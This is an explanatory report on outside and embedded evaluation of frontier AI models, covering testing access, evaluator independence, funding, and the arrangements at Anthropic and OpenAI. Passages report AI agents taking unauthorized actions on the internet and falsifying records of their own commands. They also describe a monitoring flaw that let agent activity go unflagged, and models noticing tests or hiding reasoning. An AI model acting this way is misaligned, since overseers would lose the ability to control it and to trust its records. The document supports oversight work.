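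Delay may be the biggest drawback. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. If evaluators had needed four weeks with the finished model, testing would have taken up more than a third of the time between releases. Giving evaluators an early version reduces the delay, but that version may differ from the one customers get.

Outside evaluators can also waste time rediscovering problems the company already knows about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests giving outside testers a list of known vulnerabilities before they attack a model's safeguards. This saves effort, but testers who see the list first may be less likely to look for very different kinds of vulnerabilities.

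These concerns justify some limits better than others. Fear of theft is a reason to keep outsiders away from the weights, but a poor one for giving an evaluator three days instead of three weeks with an interface the company already controls.

### When a review is cheaper than a second test

A company can avoid some of these problems by asking outsiders to review its method instead of repeating its test. A review takes far less computing power and doesn't require a copy of the model. It makes the most sense when the original experiment was expensive, the company kept good records, and the main doubt is whether the test measured the right thing. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss was a good candidate for review because few outsiders could have repeated it.

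The Frontier Model Forum considers these reviews most valuable early on, while the company can still change the test. If a reviewer finds a flaw after the experiment, the company may have to choose between an expensive second run and an unreliable result.

Choosing a review to save effort is a mistake if the likely problem is a coding error. Outsiders can instead repeat just the results that matter most. The Forum suggests concentrating on findings that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. For a model far below any threshold, a targeted check of the company's work may be enough.

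Reviews can also be slow. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 12 March 2026, 29 days after the date of the version it first received, and spent some of that time assessing a revised version. In May, it published its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. A review saves computing power and reduces the risk of theft, but it still takes weeks of skilled work, and the company has to answer the reviewers' questions.

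### When the test itself does harm

Outside testing also caused harm in 2026. One case involved misconfigured tests run with Irregular. In another, AI agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the UK institute's July runs.

In-house tests can go wrong in the same way, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Realistic hacking tests are dangerous because they require a capable model, weakened safeguards and something worth attacking. Each additional organisation that runs them is another place where someone can set up the network incorrectly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, closer monitoring and tighter sandboxes (isolated computer environments) all help, but that it is hard to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than its builders.

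Safer tests can be very expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had made public. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments are also bidding. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. According to Canal, one frontier AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but expose real systems to the test.

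OpenAI's promised review of how it handles requests for lowered safeguards or internet access is a reasonable response to such incidents, but stricter checks could make it slower or harder for careful evaluators to get access. A company could limit this problem by approving an evaluator's isolated test environment once, well before a launch, and then checking only what has changed.

### Is access or capacity the tighter limit?

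METR has argued that companies' unwillingness to share access and information limits outside evaluation more than a lack of evaluators does. It has an interest in saying so, but it has also admitted that its own capacity is limited and that it couldn't promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice.

The short testing windows support METR's claim. Even the UK institute, the largest outside tester, got only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. More employees would have helped it run more tests at once, but it still would not have had time to study the results and design better tests. Chan attributes the short windows, restricted connections and expensive benchmarks to a system in which developers grant access voluntarily. He told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side."

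Other work is limited more by capacity than by access. Few testers also know a field such as biosecurity well, and developers can't change that by being more cooperative. If every major company offered four weeks of access to every new model next month, the small non-profits would probably have to turn some offers down. Canal is limited by money, and longer access would not make software flaws cheaper.

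METR's claim therefore holds best for how long and how deeply outsiders can examine a particular model, and less well for how many models they can cover. The two limits also reinforce each other. Almost no company lets outsiders see a model's activations, so evaluators have little reason to hire specialists in reading them. Companies can then say, with some justification, that few outsiders would know how to use the access.

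## How independent are the independent evaluators?

Evaluators can depend on a developer in five ways. They may take its money, need its permission to test, let it approve what they publish, exchange staff with it, or share its assumptions about risk. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but most of its model evaluations have relied on access that a company could have refused.

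### Payment

An evaluator that earns fees from a developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Without falsifying anything, it could choose an easier test, or stop investigating a strange result once it has enough material for a report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper adds that studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives bias results in management's favour. This evidence comes from accounting, though, and AI evaluators may behave differently.

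METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Donors can also create bias, because those who give to METR out of fear of an AI catastrophe may be more interested in alarming results than in dull ones.

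In a 2025 fundraising post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, listed METR's free use of companies' models among its conflicting incentives. She said several companies also gave it ongoing free access for research unconnected to any evaluation. The earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that companies had given METR computing credits and non-public access.

Free use of models is worth a lot to a small non-profit. A time-horizon evaluation that took 1,000 runs of five million tokens each would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. METR could probably raise that for one important model, but paying for years of research on many models would be much harder.

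The other item on Barnes's list was donations from employees of AI companies. In 2025, METR was open to these as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. In principle, almost half of METR's money could have come from people whose salaries and shares depended on the companies it tested. METR's *Why donate?* now says it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Former employees and outside investors can hold the same shares, so a gift from one of them could create a similar conflict. METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

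Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate until better arrangements exist. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can't use them to reward it. These rules don't remove the incentive to please a developer in the hope of another contract.

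In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose. The change makes it easier to raise money from investors, who may care more than donors do about repeat business.

The government institutes don't need developers' fees, so they won't lose a customer by publishing a critical report. Their difficulty is political, because a government may want an AI company to invest in the country or supply its public services while its institute is testing that company's models. Commercial firms' independence is most at risk, especially if one developer accounts for most of their income. Accenture, which is to supply Anthropic's embedded evaluators, is also Anthropic's business partner.

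### Access that a developer can withdraw

A developer that doesn't pay an evaluator can still punish it by refusing access to the next model. An evaluator that fears this may soften its report without being asked.

In its report on four companies, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR challenged companies' redactions only when it considered the missing material fairly important. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

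Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing. But if an evaluator cuts such claims only when they are unflattering, its report will be biased towards the company even if every sentence in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing these choices, which readers could not have detected otherwise.

Two cases also suggest that evaluators can criticise a company and keep their access. Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Anthropic still sent it Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In May 2026, METR wrote in its executive summary that it did not think Anthropic's report on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. By August, METR was studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

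In both cases, the evaluator spoke up. If another evaluator kept quiet to protect its access, the public would probably never hear about it. Neither evaluator told the public that a finished model was too dangerous to sell, so these cases don't show how a developer would respond to a verdict that would cost it so much money.

Once a model is public, evaluators can test it and report the results without the developer's help, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They still need the developer's help to test a model that the company uses only internally.

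The government institutes also rely on developers' cooperation, but from a stronger position. A company that shuts out a government may invite regulation and loses advice that draws on secret intelligence about hackers or weapons. A small non-profit can offer useful findings and some credibility, but the company might get these from another non-profit.

### Control over publication

When a report needs the developer's approval, the developer can remove a finding or delay publication until fewer people care. The evaluator may also leave out a sentence that it expects the company's lawyers to reject.

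METR's publication terms have varied with the agreement for each project rather than steadily improving. Its May 2026 report on four companies needed nobody's approval, but a month later METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR's assurance that OpenAI's reviews left its conclusions alone is plausible, but anyone who wanted to confirm it would need the unedited text.

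Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports disclose more. METR published both the original and updated versions of its May review, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can therefore check which criticisms METR dropped after the company responded, and why.

In its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions. It considered their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material. Such a review is useful because the public can't read the redacted passages, but an outsider who has read them can say whether they would change a reader's mind.

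Confidentiality also affects the evaluator's own quality control. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know a model's capabilities, the testing schedule or even which developer made the model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge a mistaken result. Apollo similarly starts each project at its highest level of secrecy and requires staff to justify sharing more.

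| Evaluator | Main source of money | Rules on conflicts | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus free model use from developers | No funding from AI companies; no donations from frontier companies' employees; discloses remaining conflicts | Depends on the project; some reports need a developer's approval |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees from clients, including developers | No fees tied to results; no side grants or investments; staff with a financial interest stand aside | Starts from secrecy and redacts sensitive details |
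| Government institutes | Taxes | Rules for public officials | The government decides, within its agreements with developers |
| Commercial firms | Client fees | Depend on the firm and the contract | Usually the client decides |

### Staff and careers

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. They may still have friends there or hope to return. Some may own shares, because AI companies often make employees wait before they can sell. Koivula and Tlaie warn that even without fraud, any such tie could make an evaluator less critical.

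Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, has collected examples of people moving between evaluators and AI companies. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior figures at the institute came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One Apollo employee left for Google DeepMind, and two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally and hopes to use that knowledge to design better ones.

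Alfour wants evaluators to have a different culture from the companies, friends outside them, and careers that don't lead back to them. Otherwise, he argues, evaluators will look for the same problems as the developers and will want their reports to seem reasonable to people they know. Criticizing the companies might also hurt their job prospects.

Readers of his essay objected that expertise is scarce. Financial regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission also hire from the industry they oversee, because they need people who understand it. An evaluator that refused to hire from the industry might be more independent but worse at finding problems. Barnes makes a related point about METR, which competes with AI companies for researchers because it has to assess arguments that depend on small details of how a company trained its model.

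One reader also thought it unfair to treat former jobs and friendships as proof of bias. Alfour had mentioned that the head of safety at the American institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, and another reader pointed out that this was nine years earlier. People can live or work together and still disagree in public, so on this view critics should examine what evaluators do.

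Alfour replied that a connection can be evidence without being proof, and that it becomes more valuable as evidence when companies hide their conduct. He accepted that a few senior people from the industry could be an advantage, but said the whole pattern worried him. He is right that such ties make bias more likely. They can't show that a particular report is wrong, but they are a good reason for rules. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation, which covers shares, but it's harder to write a rule about friendship or a job someone hopes to get in two years.

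### Shared assumptions about risk

An evaluator could be honest, take no money from developers and still repeat their mistakes because it thinks about danger the same way. If METR and Anthropic both trust tests that can't detect a well-hidden problem, as Redwood Research fears, their agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence than it seems.

METR also has to judge safety policies that, by its own account, it helped to inspire. Accountants use the term self-review for the danger that arises when an auditor examines work it helped to produce. METR may know better than anyone how such a policy should work, but it may also be slower to notice if the whole approach is mistaken.

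Specialists from older industries could provide a check on the field's habits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that safety practices in frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Standards for other products call for setting safety goals and criteria for acceptable risk at the start. METR has similarly objected that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour would count against its conclusion. So a reviewer from within the field can question its habits, but one from aviation or nuclear power might have started by asking for such criteria.

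### Are evaluators subordinate to developers?

In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour argues that evaluators are subordinate to the companies they test, which is a stronger claim than that they have conflicts of interest. His main reason is that the developer decides whether an evaluator gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms, while the evaluator can't impose anything on the developer. He also says that evaluators use donations and taxes to do free testing for some of the richest companies in the world, which promise almost nothing in return.

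Alfour thinks the relationship with developers also shapes what evaluators want. Evaluators call developers "partners" and display their names, so working with more companies becomes a mark of success. The public may then take an evaluator's silence about extinction as a sign that the matter isn't urgent. Alfour says insiders have told him that they can't criticise AI companies publicly because they would lose access to the models. He doesn't name these people or their employers, so nobody else can check how many there were or what they had seen.

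Alfour also has a stake in the argument. He believes governments should ban superintelligence, and he recommends that donors support ControlAI instead of evaluators.

He is largely right about the leverage, and METR's own statements support him. METR let companies drop out quietly and avoided comparing them because it needed their cooperation. He is less convincing about the results. Calling evaluators "subordinate" suggests that they will avoid embarrassing a developer, but METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research and later found it plausible that the company had crossed its own warning threshold. He also overstates his point about Apollo, since a developer that pays market rates isn't getting free testing.

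A sympathetic reader of the essay suggested setting up a competent evaluator with no connection to this social circle. This would be a good test of Alfour's claim, which would be stronger if the new group examined the same evidence as METR and reached much darker conclusions. But the group would still need access from the developers, and it would have to find staff who could understand what they were given.

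### What protects an in-house tester?

In-house teams have all these conflicts, usually in a stronger form, because the developer employs them and often gives them shares. An employee who upsets the developer may lose their job, while an outside evaluator may lose one source of access. OpenAI's disputed dismissals of safety researchers give their colleagues reason to consider the risk of being dismissed themselves.

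People can also stay quiet for financial reasons after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign exit agreements promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition and released most former employees from it.

Employees now have some legal protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger connected with catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel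 for these reports.

The law would help an employee who found that a model could assist a biological attack and that managers were hiding it. It would be less useful to a tester who thought an evaluation was rushed, because a poor test may not amount to a specific and substantial danger. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. It covers employees, so an outside evaluator who reported the same problem would have to rely on a contract or another law.

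Outside evaluators have a different sort of protection because their employer can support them against the developer. METR, for example, won't fire a researcher for delaying an OpenAI product. A company's internal critics can have some of this freedom if they report to the board instead of to the managers who want the release, but they still need the board to take their side.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

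The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system and described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

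They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers changed three things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

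The old system had produced largely worthless reports. Auditors recorded many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the false reports under the old one.

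Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment strongly supports the idea that choosing and paying one's own auditor can corrupt the result. It also bears on the argument over shared backgrounds, because the researchers got more honest reports in Gujarat by changing what the existing auditors gained from being honest, without finding auditors from a different social circle.

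For AI, who chooses the evaluator may matter as much as who pays. METR takes no fee, but a developer still decides whether to invite METR, another evaluator or nobody. Refusing money removes only one of the pressures the researchers addressed. They also made all their changes at once, so their main comparison doesn't show how much central payment would have helped without random assignment and repeat checks.

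The comparison is also weaker because a technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, while AI evaluators don't have an equally clear standard, as METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A second evaluator could still repeat a sample of the runs or reread the transcripts. That would expose careless or selective scoring, even if the two evaluators disagreed about what the scores meant.

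Gujarat's factories also had to be audited, and the regulator could punish them or shut them down. AI developers can turn most evaluators away, and few authorities could act on an honest report. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. Random assignment won't achieve much if only three organisations can test a model for scheming and two are busy.

The auditors in Gujarat invented or adjusted measurements on a large scale. No comparable misconduct by METR, Apollo or the government institutes has come to light. If these evaluators are biased, the bias probably lies in which questions they ask and how strongly they state the answers. Repeating a measurement is much worse at catching that kind of bias than at catching false data.

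### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie, who work at AI safety non-profits, propose a fund similar to Gujarat's central pool. Frontier developers would pay into this AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with another contract.

They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when the largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Even $10 million would pay for at least 16 limited audits at the highest price Brundage and colleagues estimate. A levy on capital spending would fall more heavily on companies that build their own data centres, such as Google, than on those that rent computing power.

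The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the new fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and decide who was qualified to test. Philanthropists could also contribute. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

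How well the plan protects evaluators' independence depends on who controls the non-profit. The Forum's members are the developers. If they could choose the fund's managers or stop paying when they disliked a report, they would still have influence over evaluators as a group, though less over any one of them. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would need a law.

Koivula and Tlaie would also require an evaluator that works with a single company to move on after a fixed period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Rotation would limit cosy relationships, but knowledge would be lost with each change. METR's May review of Anthropic drew on confidential information from an earlier review, and a new evaluator would have had to start without it. With so few qualified evaluators, the fund might also soon run out of replacements.

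A fund alone can't give an evaluator access or the right to publish. Koivula and Tlaie recognise the access problem, and say that evaluators must have sufficient access under arrangements that protect companies' secrets. They hope that, over time, formal accreditation and liability laws would strengthen the system, and insurers would offer lower premiums to companies that accept credible assessments. But insurers have little experience of pricing a global AI catastrophe, so companies may wait a long time for lower premiums.

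A smaller reform would take the choice of evaluator away from a company's managers without setting up a new institution. After Enron collapsed, American law made independent board members responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, although the company still paid. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, could play a similar role. It can request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time.

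## Can evaluators placed inside the company do better?

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the developer's offices. This solves many of the access problems that outside testers face. It does much less to make the evaluator independent, because the developer still chooses who does the evaluation and can end the arrangement.

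### What an evaluator can see from inside

Outside testers usually examine a model, but much of the danger may lie in how the company uses it. Long before releasing a model, and sometimes with no plan to release it, a developer uses it to run AI agents that write code, run experiments and help train other models. Whether that is safe depends on which systems the agents can reach, what software monitors them and how quickly someone reads the alerts. Outsiders can't test any of this through the interface that customers use.

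*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March 2026. By changing a single setting, METR could make Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitoring system would probably ignore it. METR thought that someone who didn't know Anthropic's systems would have been unlikely to spot the flaw.

Inside access also lets evaluators check whether a reassuring figure is misleading. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1 percent of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator with access to the live system can ask what such a figure leaves out and send test traffic through the system to see whether anything flags it.

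Versions of a model saved during training can provide evidence that the finished model doesn't. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. A model might later learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. An evaluator who can test the saved versions could see the mentions increase and then disappear, and look for the cause in the training data from that period.

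Outside evaluators can also miss mistakes in training. Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error made it base rewards partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes. That could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals its intentions. An outsider with only the finished model would have had almost no way to discover the error.

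Evaluators also have to check incident records, which show who saw an alert, when they saw it and what they did. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, they found that agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their own commands. Evaluators are more likely to notice missing or falsified records if they can compare several kinds of record and question the people who run the systems.

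Working on site can be more secure than working remotely, because an embedded evaluator can use the company's own computers and nobody has to send keys to unreleased models over the internet. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models. An embedded evaluator may overhear trade secrets, but the company can require a waiting period before the evaluator joins a competitor, while its own employees may be free to leave for one immediately.

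### Seven questions to settle first

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before work starts. Staff from METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from such arrangements, commented on the paper.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models follow their developers' intentions | All three, as a minimum |
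| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should reviews happen? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, on top of continuous access |
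| What should the contract cover? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All four, before work starts |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body |

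Continuous access is the most demanding of these recommendations. The case for it is that companies constantly change their models, tools and monitoring, so a finding from a three-week visit may soon be out of date. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but the deadline may discourage evaluators from following an unexpected lead. The Hugging Face investigation was planned for two days on site but took six. An evaluator who stays can also check whether a fix works. Where continuous access isn't yet practical, the paper recommends regular reviews that end when the evaluators have enough evidence.

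If the company decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose moments when it expects good results. Food and nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits to avoid this problem, but such visits are hard to arrange when evaluators need security checks and company laptops. Evaluators who already work inside the company can examine a system on any working day with little notice.

The paper would let companies redact sensitive information from the published reports, but not findings that merely make them look bad. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The company would then publish a response explaining which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others. Quarterly reports would also match the default schedule in California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to send the state summaries of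 their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a company block publication altogether. More companies might take part if they had one. But they would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst, and the public would then learn only that a review had taken place.

The recommendations on escalation are less developed. At Anthropic, a serious concern would go first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, and then to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's equivalent is its Safety and Security Committee. The paper recommends that evaluators be able to go to a government body if these internal channels fail, but predicts that this will be difficult while embedding is voluntary. It does not specify how serious a concern must be to go to the board, the question a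 company and an evaluator are most likely to argue about.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

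Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Who controls publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator.

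METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These are much better terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI could legally stop it from publishing conclusions that relied on non-public information. They may also be better than Anthropic first offered. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

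Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. The first two are confidential for obvious reasons, but the case for withholding the architecture is less clear. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors. It says it will generally share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. But evaluators may need those details to know whether they have such a reason. For example, a new architecture could let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor.

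There are few results so far. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but no report labelled as the embedded team's work. METR began its study of faster research at Anthropic in August, two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test the models' safeguards, try to make the models misbehave and assess whether they act as intended. In September, Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees, though it was still working out the details (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*). In October, it said its partnerships with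 evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture therefore seems to have less access for now than the September announcement described.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, but says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* in The Straits Times.

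The two companies also do other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier, according to LexisNexis' *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption*. Accenture can therefore make money when businesses adopt the model it is evaluating, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where it was both auditor and consultant.

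Accenture can supply far more people than METR and knows how large companies use AI day to day. It is also big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small specialist firm might not be. But its deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI give it an interest in customers believing that frontier models in general are safe.

### OpenAI's contracts

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's. The company had already run a narrower trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its internal agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and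 the computers it lent them stayed in the building.

The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redacted material on their own. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published in October.

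On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible for them, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against the company. It will assess four claims:

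- Training did not reward models for subverting the company's intentions.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire's work is closer to extra technical help than to an independent evaluation, because it will study the inner workings of models during training mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults. Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

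Apollo has fairly strong rights to publish its findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are much tighter for what Apollo hears from employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms stop Apollo from publishing rumours as findings, but the public might learn of an employee's accurate warning only through a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

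Evaluators may also have trouble hearing the warning. They can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has pre-approved, and they can't read its internal Slack messages, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of NPR's reporting. They can ask to speak to others but must involve management first. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation.

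thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. On the published terms, that is hard to dispute. An employee doesn't need permission to ask a colleague in another team what worries them. The narrower design still has some value, because Apollo can test four specific claims without roaming around the company. It will do less to reveal problems that nobody thought to write into the contract.

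### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, while OpenAI was negotiating these contracts, it dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

Two of them say OpenAI linked their dismissals to outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him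 because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encouraged its researchers to work with outside organisations. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

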